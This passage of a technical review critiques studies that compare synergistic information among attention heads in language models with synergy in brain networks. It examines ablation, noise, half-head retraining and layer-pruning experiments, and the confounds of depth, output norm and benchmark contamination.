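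As suggested earlier, a common signal could make heads near the input and output redundant. If so, many layered systems might show the inverted U. The earliest Pythia-1B checkpoints did not have it, so layers alone are not enough to produce it, but layers plus any kind of training might be. One could test this by training a transformer only to copy its input. The model would still have an input end and an output end, but copying requires little combining of information. If the inverted U still appeared, the inverted U would be poor evidence of a principle of intelligence.

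Work on simulated brains also suggests that a system's synergy depends on the strengths and signs of its connections, not only on which parts are connected. Luppi, Sanz Perl and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive interactions shape mammalian brain network dynamics and computation*, built models from anatomical connections in humans, macaques and mice. In one version, activity in a region could only increase activity in the regions it connected to, while in the other it could also suppress it. In the second version, between 25% and 38% of connections were suppressive on average, depending on the species, and activity was more synergistic. This version also matched real scans better. In humans, the average correlation between simulated and measured connectivity was 0.74, compared with 0.51 for the first version. In a language model, training sets the strengths and signs of the connections.

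The parallel in **origin** is weaker. From the Pythia result, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues infer that the brain's synergistic core is "an acquired, not innate, pattern". They cite a 2025 study of infants by Thomas Varley and co-authors as preliminary support. But a newborn's brain, unlike Pythia, does not start with random weights. Infant scans reviewed in *Functional brain connectivity from the fetal period through infancy* show that some association areas have partly adult-like connection patterns before the corresponding abilities appear and with little experience of the world. These scans measure ordinary correlations between regions, not synergy, so they do not refute the inference, but they do show that "acquired" and "innate" are not the only options.

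In 2022, Luppi and colleagues found that high-synergy regions tend to express brain genes that changed unusually fast in human evolution, and that these regions expanded most in humans compared with chimpanzees. Genes can guide development long after birth, so a pattern that appears in infancy need not come from learning. To separate learning from maturation, researchers would have to compare infants of the same age whose experience differed.

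A third kind of system provides some evidence that learning and synergy go together. *Evolving reservoir computers reveal bidirectional coupling between predictive power and emergent dynamics* studies reservoir computers, which are small recurrent networks in which training changes only the output connections. Learning increased the synergistic information about the task that these networks read out. This supports a general link between synergy and prediction, and makes the link less specific to brains and language models, since reservoir computers are far simpler than either.

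To test **vulnerability** in a language model, researchers disable high-synergy heads and measure how much performance falls, whereas the brain studies measure how synergy changes when a drug or illness affects the whole system. Ding and colleagues compared their 540 controls with 538 people with schizophrenia. Average synergy was lower in the patients on all seven scanners, with the largest differences in the default mode and frontoparietal networks, while average redundancy did not differ. Two smaller datasets gave similar maps, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.48.

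The schizophrenia finding is reproducible, but it does not show that damage to a high-synergy region harms thinking more than equal damage elsewhere. Raw synergy can also fall because total information falls, as happened in the psychedelic-drug recordings. Comparing patients with injuries of similar size in high- and low-synergy regions would most closely match the language-model experiments. Researchers could also run the brain experiment on a language model by adding the same slight noise to every head and measuring which heads lost the most synergy.

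### Heads and regions, tokens and scans

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues chose attention heads as their units because of a "functional analogy" with brain regions. The analogy has some basis, since both do partly specialised work within a larger system, and both can be described by one number per time step.

A brain region's signal combines the activity of a very large number of neurons, whereas an attention head performs a single operation. Each region is also physically connected to only some of the others, and transformers have no close equivalent because all heads share one residual stream. In the 2022 study, redundancy was relatively stronger between directly connected regions, and synergy was relatively stronger between regions without a direct connection.

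The time steps are harder to compare. Each token corresponds to one pass through the model, while the scanner takes images at fixed intervals regardless of brain activity. Neural signals can cross the brain several times between two scans, so the brain analysis misses most of these exchanges as they happen, just as the language-model analysis misses transfers within a single token.

The brain signals and the output norms probably differ in persistence. Luppi and colleagues filtered the brain signals to keep only fluctuations slower than 0.09 cycles per second, whereas the output norms are not filtered this way. The fastest remaining wave takes about 11 seconds, or 15 scans, per cycle and has a correlation of 0.92 between one scan and the next. Slower waves have even higher correlations. If no later processing changed this, two unrelated regions would have a persistent synergy of at least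 1.85 nats under MMI. The researchers' correction for the delayed response of blood flow may alter that figure, but this kind of recording inherently produces smooth signals.

The conditions also differed, because the volunteers were at rest while the models were always answering a prompt. A fairer comparison would use people who were reading or speaking, with recordings fast enough to follow single words, and would give a language model the same text.

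The comparison can still be useful despite these differences, because a common measure can apply to systems made of different parts. But the more the parts differ, the more a similar result may depend on the methods the analyses share: persistent synergy, rank differences and averages over all partners.

### A common principle or a computational description

The two language-model groups now take different views of what the resemblance means. Zhang and colleagues initially went at least as far as the January study. In their first version, they defined the "energy loss" of a layer as

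$$\frac{\lVert x_l\rVert}{\lVert x_{l-1}\rVert}\,(1-\cos\theta),$$

where $x_{l-1}$ and $x_l$ are the vectors before and after layer $l$ and $\theta$ is the angle between them. The value was highest in the middle layers, and the researchers wrote that this "perfectly mirrors primate brain economy", in which central hubs consume the most glucose.

The formula does not measure energy. A layer that turns the vector by 60 degrees without changing its length scores 0.5, and one that leaves its direction unchanged scores 0. Layers of the same design carry out nearly the same amount of arithmetic for each token, however far they turn the vector. In the brain, Luppi and colleagues report a correlation of 0.40 between the synergy gradient and an index of how much glucose a region uses beyond what its oxygen use would predict, but the language-model data contain no corresponding result.

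In the revised version, Zhang and colleagues describe their claims as "purely computational" and say they are not arguing for biological equivalence. They still use the neuroscience term "plasticity", but only to mean a model's ability to keep working after it loses components. Their remaining claim, that middle layers turn information about particular tokens into more abstract rules, does not depend on how the brain works.

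Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues hold the stronger view that the shared arrangement suggests a computational necessity, because brains and language models differ greatly in material and in how they learn. Their best evidence is the position of the core, which nobody built into the models. The main weakness is that two systems are very few for a claim about intelligence in general, especially since the researchers chose the analysis of the second to match the first.

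The stronger view does have the advantage of producing predictions about the brain:

- The synergistic core should emerge during development.
- It should be especially vulnerable to disease. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite frontotemporal dementia and the loss of synapses in Alzheimer's disease.
- Its circuits should change more during learning from rewards than during learning from correct examples.
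- Stimulating it should impair a person's ability to transfer a learned rule to a new situation, but not the ability to carry out the task already learned.

The first two predictions are weak tests. Many features of the brain emerge during development, and the researchers already knew about the dementia findings when they made the second prediction. The third prediction is more specific, but it extrapolates to human learning from a result obtained by retraining one small model.

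The prediction about stimulation would be the most informative to test, because it specifies one ability that should be impaired and one that should not. A good experiment would also stimulate association areas with lower synergy scores. If this caused the same impairment, the result would support the familiar idea that association cortex helps people generalise, but it would not show that synergy plays a role.

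## Intervention: removing, disturbing and retraining synergistic components

Both research groups damaged language models' high-synergy heads and measured the effect, because recordings cannot show whether a model needs those heads. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also retrained half of a model's heads at a time to see which half's retraining improved the model more.

### Why synergy should be fragile

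As the coin examples showed, losing one source destroys synergistic information but leaves redundant information intact. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues therefore expect damage to synergistic components to be harmful and damage to redundant ones to have little effect. Riedl and Rosas point to a possible exception in a study by Patricio Orio and co-authors, where noise could strengthen higher-order structure in a complex system.

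This prediction does not follow automatically from the studies' scores, because a pair of heads with a higher synergy score can be less fragile. Under MMI, two unrelated heads that each keep their own random bit have 2 bits of persistent synergy, and removing one head loses only that head's bit. The parity pair scores only 1 bit, but removing either head destroys all of it.

Losing information also need not damage the answer. Both groups' scores are calculated without using the model's answer. If no later layer uses the parity of two heads, the model could lose both without changing its text. Another head might have no synergy with any other head but be the only one that copies a name from the question into the answer, so the model would get the name wrong without it.

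Redundancy does not guarantee robustness either, because later layers may need more than one copy of the information. Suppose two heads each add 1 to the same direction in the residual stream when the subject of a sentence is plural, and a later MLP block chooses a plural verb only if the total exceeds 1.5. The output of either head is enough to tell whether the subject is plural, so the information is redundant. But removing one head lowers the total to 1, and the model writes a singular verb.

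A score for heads could take the answer into account, for example by using the probability of the correct answer as its target. This would also fit Riedl and Rosas's criterion for emergence. Neither group calculated such a score, so only the experiments that damage heads connect synergy to performance.

The fragility argument works best for removing one component at a time. If four heads hold the same bit, the model loses it only when all four are removed. An experiment that damages a quarter of all heads, chosen for their redundancy, may damage every copy at once. If the model still performs well, either heads outside the damaged group hold further copies or the damaged heads matter little for the task, because any backups within the group were damaged too.

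### Switching off heads in order of synergy

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues switched off attention heads cumulatively, starting with those with the highest synergy-redundancy rank, and compared the results with those from five random orders. In DeepSeek V2 Lite Chat, they did the same with experts.

To measure the effect, they first had the intact model write a response. The intact and damaged models then both read this response, and at each position each model gave a probability for every possible next token. The researchers call the average difference between these probabilities the behaviour divergence:

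$$\text{Behaviour divergence}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{x}p_t(x)\ln\frac{p_t(x)}{q_t(x)}$$

Here $p_t(x)$ is the intact model's probability for token $x$ at position $t$, $q_t(x)$ is the damaged model's, and $T$ is the number of tokens in the response. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero if they are identical. For a response of two tokens and a vocabulary of two words, the calculation might look like this:

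| Position | Intact model | Damaged model | Divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | "yes" 90%, "no" 10% | "yes" 60%, "no" 40% | 0.23 |
| 2 | "yes" 60%, "no" 40% | "yes" 40%, "no" 60% | 0.08 |

The behaviour divergence is the average, 0.15 nats. Both models prefer "yes" at the first position, yet the divergence there is about three times as large as at the second, where they prefer different words. The measure therefore tracks how much the probabilities change, not how many mistakes the damaged model makes. A model that switched to an equally good synonym would also score above zero.

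Using the same text for both models prevents one early mistake from affecting the rest of the response, but it also means that the measure leaves out how errors build up when a damaged model writes its own text.

In all four models, removing heads or experts in order of synergy, highest first, changed behaviour more than removing them at random. The experiment did not test removing the most redundant components first, so it does not show that those are safer to remove than average.

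Removing heads in order of synergy may also concentrate the damage in fewer layers than removing them at random. Removing a quarter of the heads in Gemma 3 4B (68 heads) at random takes about two of the eight heads in each layer, so every layer can still move information between tokens. If the 68 most synergistic heads were packed into as few layers as possible, removing them would leave eight layers with no attention heads. That could harm the model more than random removal, even if every head were equally important.

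For the experts in DeepSeek, one confounder is how often the router selects each one. The more often an expert is used, the more tokens are affected when it is switched off. If frequent use also raises an expert's synergy score, the ablation result could reflect usage rather than synergy. Comparing experts with equal usage but different synergy scores would test this.

### Adding noise on competition mathematics

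Behaviour can change without getting worse, so Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also measured accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems. They added Gaussian noise to the 25% most synergistic heads, the redundant heads or random heads. In each selected head, they perturbed the weights that compute its queries and the part of the output matrix that writes its result to the residual stream. In DeepSeek, they added noise to all the parameters of the selected experts.

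Accuracy fell most when the researchers added noise to the synergistic heads, less when they added it to random heads, and least when they added it to the redundant heads. They had ranked the heads using the 60 general prompts, whose arithmetic questions are far easier than MATH, so they did not tune the ranking to the benchmark. The redundant heads cluster in the early and late layers, yet adding noise to them reduced accuracy least, which partly answers the objection about concentrated damage.

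However, equal noise in the weights does not produce equal disturbances in the residual stream. If $v$ is a head's output and $W$ its part of the output matrix, the head normally contributes $Wv$. Adding a random matrix $E$ changes this to $Wv+Ev$. If the entries of $E$ are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the residual stream has $d$ dimensions, the length of the extra term is about

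$$\lVert Ev\rVert\approx\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\lVert v\rVert.$$

The last factor is the L2 norm that the researchers recorded to calculate synergy, so the same noise disturbs a head twice as much if its output has twice the norm. The paper's Methods section describes no adjustment for this. If high-synergy heads also tend to have large outputs, adding noise to those heads would harm the model more whether or not synergy matters. The existing recordings include every head's average norm, which is enough to check this.

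### Removing heads on school mathematics

Zhang and colleagues removed heads by setting each head's query weights and its part of the output matrix to zero, and measured accuracy on GSM8K. They compared removing the heads with the highest synergy relative to redundancy first, removing those with the lowest first, and removing heads in random order.

This is a valid way to isolate one head, but not every ablation method is. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, examined a natural but mistaken method, which zeroes part of the attention output after the output matrix has already mixed the heads together. In GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads, the effects measured this way correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

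Zhang and colleagues report that removing high-scoring heads first consistently reduced accuracy more than removing low-scoring heads first, and "typically" more than removing random ones. The results by model are:

- **Gemma3-12B** is the example in the main text of the revision, where high-scoring heads have the greater effect.
- **Qwen3-4B** loses accuracy faster when high-scoring heads go first than in either of the other orders.
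- **Qwen3-8B** shows the same ordering.
- **Qwen3-14B** keeps a gap between high-scoring and random heads, although the researchers suggest that a larger model can compensate better for lost heads.
- **Llama-3.1-8B** fits the general pattern according to their summary, but their discussion of it mainly explains what a faster drop than random would imply.

The first version of the paper made the stronger claim that losing key heads causes a performance crash of "up to 400 percent". Accuracy cannot fall by more than 100% of its starting value, so the figure might describe a different measure or a ratio between two drops, but the text does not define it.

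Accuracy on GSM8K can exaggerate differences between heads because its problems take several steps. Suppose a problem has ten steps and any mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time solves 82% of such problems, while one that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 35%. A modest drop in accuracy per step can therefore look like a collapse of reasoning. A damaged model might also fail to state its answer in the expected form and be marked wrong even if its reasoning were correct.

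The problem reverses when accuracy is very low, because further damage can barely lower it. Huang found that GPT-2 small scored 0% on simple addition, so removing heads could not reduce its accuracy. The log-probability of the correct answer still varied, however. If the GSM8K curves fall to zero after a modest number of removals, only their early part can distinguish between the three orders. Measuring log-probability as well would make more of each curve informative.

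Zhang and colleagues also left the first and last layers out of the experiment, to focus on internal computation rather than input and output handling. This may exclude the heads that would count against their account. When GPT-2 small had to repeat a short sequence of words in Huang's study, three of the five most important heads were in the first layer and one was in the last. Nobody has published synergy scores for those heads, and copying words is much simpler than solving a mathematics problem. But if some low-scoring heads in the first or last layer of the newer models are equally important, leaving them out makes low-scoring heads look safer to remove than they are.

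It is also unclear whether the damage is specific to reasoning. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found large changes in behaviour on general prompts, which suggests that it may not be. In Huang's study, the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.078$). In a larger run, the difference shrank from 0.139 to 0.056 nats ($p=0.274$). A similar test of high-synergy heads could compare the loss on multi-step problems with the loss on simple grammar corrections.

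### Separating synergy from position

The most serious weakness of both sets of experiments is that random heads come from every depth, while high-synergy heads come mostly from the middle. Suppose that damaging a head in the middle third of a model costs 3 units of performance and damaging any other head costs 1, whatever its synergy. The three groups might then compare as follows:

| Damaged heads | Share in the middle third | Average cost per head |
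| --- | --- | --- |
| Synergistic | 80% | 2.6 |
| Random | 33% | 1.7 |
| Redundant | 10% | 1.2 |

This is the order that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found on MATH, but here synergy has no effect at all.

A depth-matched control removes this explanation. The researcher counts the selected heads in each layer, then draws the same number of unselected heads from that layer. Repeating the draw many times shows whether intervening on the selected heads does more damage than intervening on others at the same depth. Neither group describes such a control, and nobody else appears to have run one for synergy scores. Zhang and colleagues left out the first and last layers, but this does little to match depth, since 34 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-8B remain.

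Other kinds of head have passed such a test. Huang compared the five heads selected for copying with 1,000 sets of other heads from the same layers. Removing a selected head lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.051 for the matched heads, and none of the 1,000 sets had as large an effect as the selected set. Huang chose the heads using half of the examples and tested them on the other half, so the result was not due only to a lucky selection.

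The control can also overturn a finding. Kadir and Sonntag (2026, *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*) tested heads that attend to the relevant part of an image in a model that processes images and text. They selected twelve sets of 100 heads in different ways. When they stopped the heads from attending to the image, performance fell far more for two of the sets than for any of 250 matched random sets. But when they forced the heads to attend to a particular region, no selected set influenced the answer significantly more than matched random sets did.

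Random sets in the second test scored anywhere from −0.34 to 0.84, so a comparison with only one of them could have supported almost any conclusion. The January study used five random orders, which is better than one but still few. In the rank test that Kadir and Sonntag use, the $p$-value with $n$ random sets is at least $1/(n+1)$. With five orders, it cannot be lower than about 0.17, however large the difference is.

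Selected heads are hard to match with other heads from the same layer when the selection includes most of that layer. *Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of reasoning in language models, made this kind of comparison on MATH problems. Its largest test selected 512 heads, including a majority of the heads in some late layers. If the selection includes 60% of a layer's heads, at least a third of an equally large comparison group must also come from the selection. This overlap makes the selected heads look more similar to the unselected heads than they are.

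A simpler design for the synergistic core would split the heads in every layer in half by synergy score, then remove the higher-scoring halves in one test and the lower-scoring halves in another. Both groups would then have the same number of heads at every depth. The tests could also avoid floor and ceiling effects by using only problems that the intact model solves between 10% and 90% of the time, as *Thought Anchors* does.

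Of the existing experiments, the one on Llama-3.1-8B comes closest to a matched comparison. Its high- and low-scoring heads are interleaved across the intermediate layers, so the two removal orders affect more similar depths than in Qwen3-8B. A clear gap between the two orders in Llama would therefore be better evidence for synergy than the same gap in Qwen3-8B. Counting the heads each order removes from each layer would show how close the match is.

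### Simpler scores and a direct test of coordination

A synergy score would also have to outperform simpler ways of ranking heads. One is the average size of a head's output, because removing a head that writes a large vector to the residual stream changes more. Another is how well a head's current value predicts its next one, which MMI can count as synergy. A third is low redundancy alone, since a head can have a high synergy-redundancy rank without much synergy. Neither group describes removing heads in any of these orders.

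If removing high-synergy heads did more damage than removing depth-matched heads with outputs of the same size, the synergy score would clearly identify important heads. This would still not show that synergy makes them important, because removing a head removes everything it does. Riedl and Rosas call the synergistic core "causally necessary" for capabilities that demand integration, but the experiments manipulate heads, not the synergy between them.

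An experiment could disrupt the coordination itself by replacing the outputs of two heads with recordings of the same heads from elsewhere in the text. In one condition, both replacements would come from the same position, which preserves the relationship between the heads. In the other, they would come from different positions, which breaks it. Both conditions would feed the model outputs that do not belong to the current token, so if the second did more damage, the difference would be evidence that the model uses the combination of the two heads.

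Replacing outputs in this way would also avoid a problem that Huang raises with setting them to zero. Working heads never output exactly zero during training, so part of the damage from zeroing them may come from giving later layers unfamiliar input rather than from lost information.

### Retraining half of the heads

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues then asked whether the core is also the best part of a model to train. They used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, and updated only half of its heads at a time: the most synergistic half, the most redundant half or a random half.

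The researchers compared two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce worked solutions, in this case from the OpenMathInstruct-2 dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions and receives a reward for good ones. The researchers used an algorithm called GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same problem. If two of eight attempts are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the two attempts above that average more likely and the other six less likely.

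The reinforcement learning used problems from the MATH training set and ran for 5,000 steps, with eight attempts per step. The researchers repeated the training five times for each choice of heads and tested the models on MATH. Training the synergistic half of the heads gave the highest accuracy. After supervised fine-tuning, the three choices of heads did not differ significantly.

They report the size of the advantage as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two group means divided by the pooled standard deviation $s$ of the individual runs, with a correction for small samples:

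$$g=\left(1-\frac{3}{4(n_1+n_2)-9}\right)\frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{s}$$

With five runs in each group, the correction factor is 0.90. The synergistic half had an advantage of about $g = 1.4$ over the random half and about $g = 5.0$ over the redundant half. Both are very large by the usual conventions, but $g$ does not measure how many more problems the model solved. A $g$ of 1.4 could come from an advantage of one percentage point if the runs have a standard deviation of 0.65 points, or from ten points if the standard deviation is 6.5.

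Five runs also leave considerable uncertainty about these differences. The approximate 95% confidence interval for the synergistic half's advantage over the random half is 0 to 2.8, and an ordinary t-test would give a $p$-value of about 0.04. The interval for its advantage over the redundant half is about 2.5 to 7.5. The evidence that the synergistic half is better to train than the redundant half is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is better than a random half.

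However, the repeated runs do not test the selection of heads. There is only one synergistic half and one redundant half, so all five runs for each of these halves train the same heads. The paper does not specify whether each random run used a new selection. If all five used the same one, the comparison would show only that the synergistic half is better than one particular random half. The halves also differ in depth, as in the ablation experiments.

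For each reinforcement-learning run, the researchers reported the best of six checkpoints between steps 2,500 and 5,000. Choosing the maximum makes every run look better than it is. If the six scores differ only by independent, normally distributed noise, the best is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. This raises the reported scores of all groups equally if their scores fluctuate equally, and favors groups with more erratic scores otherwise.

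Choosing the best of six checkpoints can also inflate $g$ even when scores fluctuate equally in both groups, because the best of six scores varies less between runs than a single score does. If all the variation between runs were checkpoint noise, this would reduce the standard deviation to 64% of its original value. A $g$ of 0.9 at a fixed checkpoint would then appear as 1.4. With five runs per group, 0.9 would not be statistically significant. The comparison with the redundant half would remain significant even after this adjustment. Reporting the final checkpoint, or choosing the best one on a separate set of problems, would avoid the issue.

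### Why supervised fine-tuning made no difference

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues explain the contrast by citing work that associates supervised fine-tuning with memorisation and reinforcement learning with generalisation. They suggest that a model can store memorised facts anywhere, whereas learning to generalise depends on the synergistic core. Riedl and Rosas similarly suggest that it takes reinforcement learning to "unlock" synergistic representations.

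A non-significant result does not establish that the three halves were equally good to train. With five runs per group, a t-test would miss an effect as large as the advantage of synergistic over random heads in reinforcement learning about 40% of the time. It would almost never miss one as large as the advantage over redundant heads, so that advantage probably does differ between the two training methods. But the methods also used different training data, which could explain the difference. If supervised fine-tuning improved the model little whichever half was trained, there was also little room for a difference between the halves.

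The reinforcement learning experiment also used MATH problems for both training and testing, so it did not test generalisation beyond that benchmark. According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), the developers of Qwen2.5-Math acknowledge possible contamination because the two sets are so similar. A model could therefore improve its test score by learning solutions to nearly identical training problems.

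The choice of model makes this concern more serious. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) summarises experiments on the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Random rewards contain no information about how to solve a problem, so most of this gain must come from something the model could already do. The gain largely disappeared on a newer competition, AIME 2025, and Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

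One explanation is that the model had seen the test problems before. When given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) retrained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems and found that only correct rewards produced a stable improvement. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found the same sign of contamination in Qwen3-8B but not in Llama or OLMo. Others attribute the gains to the strength of the model or to a detail of the training algorithm that amplifies a model's existing tendencies, and *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open.

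Contamination does not explain why the synergistic half improved more than the redundant half, since all three groups started from the same model. But it could reverse the interpretation of that result. If the smaller Qwen model has also memorised MATH problems, training the synergistic half may be the best way to bring out those memories rather than to teach new reasoning. Repeating the experiment with random rewards would help distinguish these explanations. If the synergistic half still gained the most, learning from correct feedback could not be the reason.

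The two training methods may also change different heads. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that GRPO altered a small, targeted set of heads that overlapped little with the middle and late heads altered by supervised fine-tuning. If most of GRPO's targets were in the synergistic half, freezing that half would block most of the improvement. If supervised fine-tuning needed heads from both halves, the choice of half would matter less. This would explain both results without a special link between synergy and generalisation. In Llama-3.2, GRPO altered many more heads across the early and middle layers, so the advantage of the synergistic half might be smaller in that model.

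A much simpler score gives a similar advantage. *Ranking and Partitioning of Attention Heads for Sparse and Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ranked heads by gradient norm before training. This norm measures how sensitive the training objective is to small changes in a head's weights. The study then applied reinforcement learning to two Qwen3 models and a Mistral model on mathematics, coding and instruction-following. Training the top half of the heads beat training the bottom half for every model and task. It also generally beat training a random half of the heads in each layer, with exceptions in the smallest model.

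Training only the most synergistic half of the heads often worked as well as training all of them, or even the whole model. This half generally kept its advantage when the other groups trained with a higher learning rate, so larger updates alone don't explain it. Synergistic heads may be good to train because they have large gradients, in which case calculating synergy would take more computation than needed to find them. Training heads with equal gradient norms but different synergy scores would show whether synergy matters independently of gradient size.

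## Evidence on middle layers from methods other than information decomposition

If middle layers have a special role in language models, methods unrelated to synergy should also detect it. Several well-known studies seem to be evidence against such a role, because they found that a model can still perform well on some tasks without many of its inner layers.

### Removing and rearranging layers

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, removed whole layers, each with its attention heads and its MLP block. To choose them, they measured how much a layer changes the direction of the vector that passes through it. If $x_l$ is the vector entering layer $l$ and $x_{l+1}$ the vector leaving it, the layer's "block influence" is

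$$\text{BI}_l = 1-\text{average of }\frac{x_l\cdot x_{l+1}}{\lVert x_l\rVert\,\lVert x_{l+1}\rVert}.$$

The layers with the lowest values go first. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers, these were layers 21 to 29, so the removed block was in the last third of the model rather than in its middle. The effect on performance varied greatly between tasks:

| Task | Intact model | Nine layers removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
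| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 45.4 | 44.0 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 71.6 | 74.7 |
| Multiple-choice common sense (HellaSwag) | 71.3 | 53.0 |
| One-sentence summaries (XSum) | 19.4 | 0.7 |

Men and colleagues also tested a compressed version of the same model. Removing nine layers left its exam score at about 43 but raised its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 8.0 to 40.8. Removing 10 of the 40 layers in the larger Llama-2-13B did less damage, lowering its summary score from 23.5 to 17.6.

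A layer with low block influence may still contribute something useful. The vector in the residual stream tends to grow longer with depth, so the same addition changes its direction less. If a layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the residual stream vector, its block influence is 0.106 when the residual stream vector has length 2 but only 0.005 when it has length 10.

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) kept the first and last few layers of Llama-2-7B and skipped a growing number around the centre, without retraining. Scores on most benchmarks declined gradually, whereas skipping one of the first layers was catastrophic for word prediction. They also ran the middle layers in reverse order, in random order, and in parallel, where each layer receives the same input. All three changes did less damage than skipping the layers. Replacing the middle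 layers with copies of the centre layer did by far the most damage.

Sun and colleagues conclude that middle layers share a representation but perform different functions. The shared representation is well supported, because the layers can use one another's outputs even in the wrong order. The difference in function is less certain. Replacing the layers with ten copies of one layer could harm the model even if the original layers had similar functions, because the copies might push the vector ten times in much the same direction.

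Lawson and Aitchison (2025), in *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, trained small models that could skip layers from the start of training. In their 12-layer design, a token might pass through the first four layers, skip the next four and resume at the ninth. Skipping was meant to reduce the computation spent on easy tokens. But with the same estimated amount of computation, these models predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers. Without a training penalty that encouraged skipping, they used nearly all their layers.

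Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues appear to cite this paper as showing that models can learn to skip middle layers entirely. That reading overstates the evidence against middle layers, because skipping them brought no advantage. Zhang and colleagues cite another paper, by Róbert Csordás, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts, for the point that extra depth does not necessarily make multi-step reasoning more efficient. This concerns what a model gains from more layers, not whether its middle layers matter more than the others.

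### Two meanings of "redundant"

In pruning studies, a layer is redundant if the model performs well without it, whereas in information decomposition, two heads are redundant if each carries the same information about a target. Neither kind of redundancy implies the other. A model can perform well without a head that always outputs the same tiny vector, even though that head's activation series contains no information that another head could share. In the earlier example of a plural subject, two heads carry the same information and the model needs both.

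A layer can therefore be both synergistic and removable, so the pruning results are compatible with the inverted U. However, they challenge the claim that the synergistic core drives behaviour. In the pruning studies, removing the first layers does the most damage, although these layers belong to the supposed redundant periphery. By contrast, Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues found that accuracy fell least when they added noise to the redundant heads.

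MLP blocks may explain part of the conflict. Men and colleagues removed the two parts of the last layer of Llama-2-7B separately:

| Part of the last layer removed | Perplexity |
| --- | --- |
| None | 7.60 |
| Attention heads | 7.65 |
| MLP block | 12.35 |
| Both | 13.37 |

The last layer mattered almost entirely because of its MLP block. If the same is true of other outer layers, a model could depend on those layers without depending much on their heads. The January study left out ordinary MLP blocks, so it would have missed this. Removing all the heads from one layer at a time, but keeping the MLP blocks, would show how widely this explanation holds.

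### Does reasoning depend more on the middle?

Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues have another explanation for the pruning results. They argue that middle layers seem dispensable because researchers tested the pruned models on tasks that require little integration of information.

The choice of task matters. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) notes that language-model studies often find that the middle-to-late layers are the most removable. It also cites work by Kim and co-authors showing that this pattern can change substantially in Llama and Qwen models when researchers select layers with a different objective.

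If Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues are right, losing middle layers should hurt reasoning more than simpler tasks. Sun and colleagues' results fit this prediction. Scores on GSM8K and the ARC science questions fell fastest under most of their changes to the layers, including skipping them. Running the layers in parallel caused a gradual decline on every benchmark except GSM8K, which suggests that mathematics depends more on layer order.

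However, errors also accumulate over the several steps of a GSM8K solution. Men and colleagues suggest that accumulated errors explain why their pruned models did badly at writing summaries, a task that involves no mathematics. The difference between GSM8K and the other benchmarks could therefore be partly due to GSM8K's longer answers.

ARC is multiple-choice, so this cannot explain its steep decline. But ARC's decline stands out less in the ShortGPT results. After losing a quarter of its layers, Llama-2-7B kept 67% of its advantage over guessing on the easier ARC questions and 68% on the harder ones, compared with 71% to 77% on three tests of everyday knowledge and common sense. On MMLU, which also includes science and mathematics, it kept 93% even after losing nine layers. The removed layers were mostly late ones, so these results are only indirect evidence about the reply.

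The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies isolates integration. A better experiment would use questions that need one, two or three steps of reasoning but all have one-token answers. Researchers could skip the same middle layers for every question and check whether the loss grows with the number of steps. They would have to repeat the test with outer layers, since harder questions might be more sensitive to skipping any layers.

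### Rules written in two vocabularies

Studies of what layers represent give more support to the idea of a distinct middle stage. Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues cite a finding that intermediate layers encode richer representations than outer ones, and other work linking intermediate layers to generalisation on unfamiliar data.

Zhang and colleagues tested the more specific idea that middle layers turn information about particular words into abstract rules. They wrote short sequences that follow patterns such as ABBA, using two vocabularies with no words in common. "Cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" both follow ABBA but share no words, so shared words cannot explain any similarity between a model's responses to them.

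The researchers first compared the vectors for the two vocabularies using centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA is high when sequences with similar vectors in one vocabulary have counterparts with similar vectors in the other. In Qwen3-8B, CKA was highest in the middle layers.

Sequence length could also explain this result. Three of the six rules in the CKA test have three words (ABA, ABB and AAB), and the other three have four. A layer that encoded only length, in the same way for both vocabularies, would have a perfect CKA of 1 without representing any rule.

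The second test avoids this problem by using six rules of equal length. Each prompt contains two complete examples of a rule, followed by the first three words of a third. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the rule from what one layer adds to the residual stream. They trained it on one vocabulary and tested it on the other. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where a similar probe was less accurate at identifying the last word in the prompt.

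Guessing among six rules gives an accuracy of 17%, but 50% is a better baseline for the paper's accuracy curves. The first three words always follow one of three patterns, and each pattern fits exactly two of the rules. A layer could therefore reach 50% from the pattern of the unfinished sequence, without using the two complete examples. Only higher accuracy would show that it had information about the full rule.

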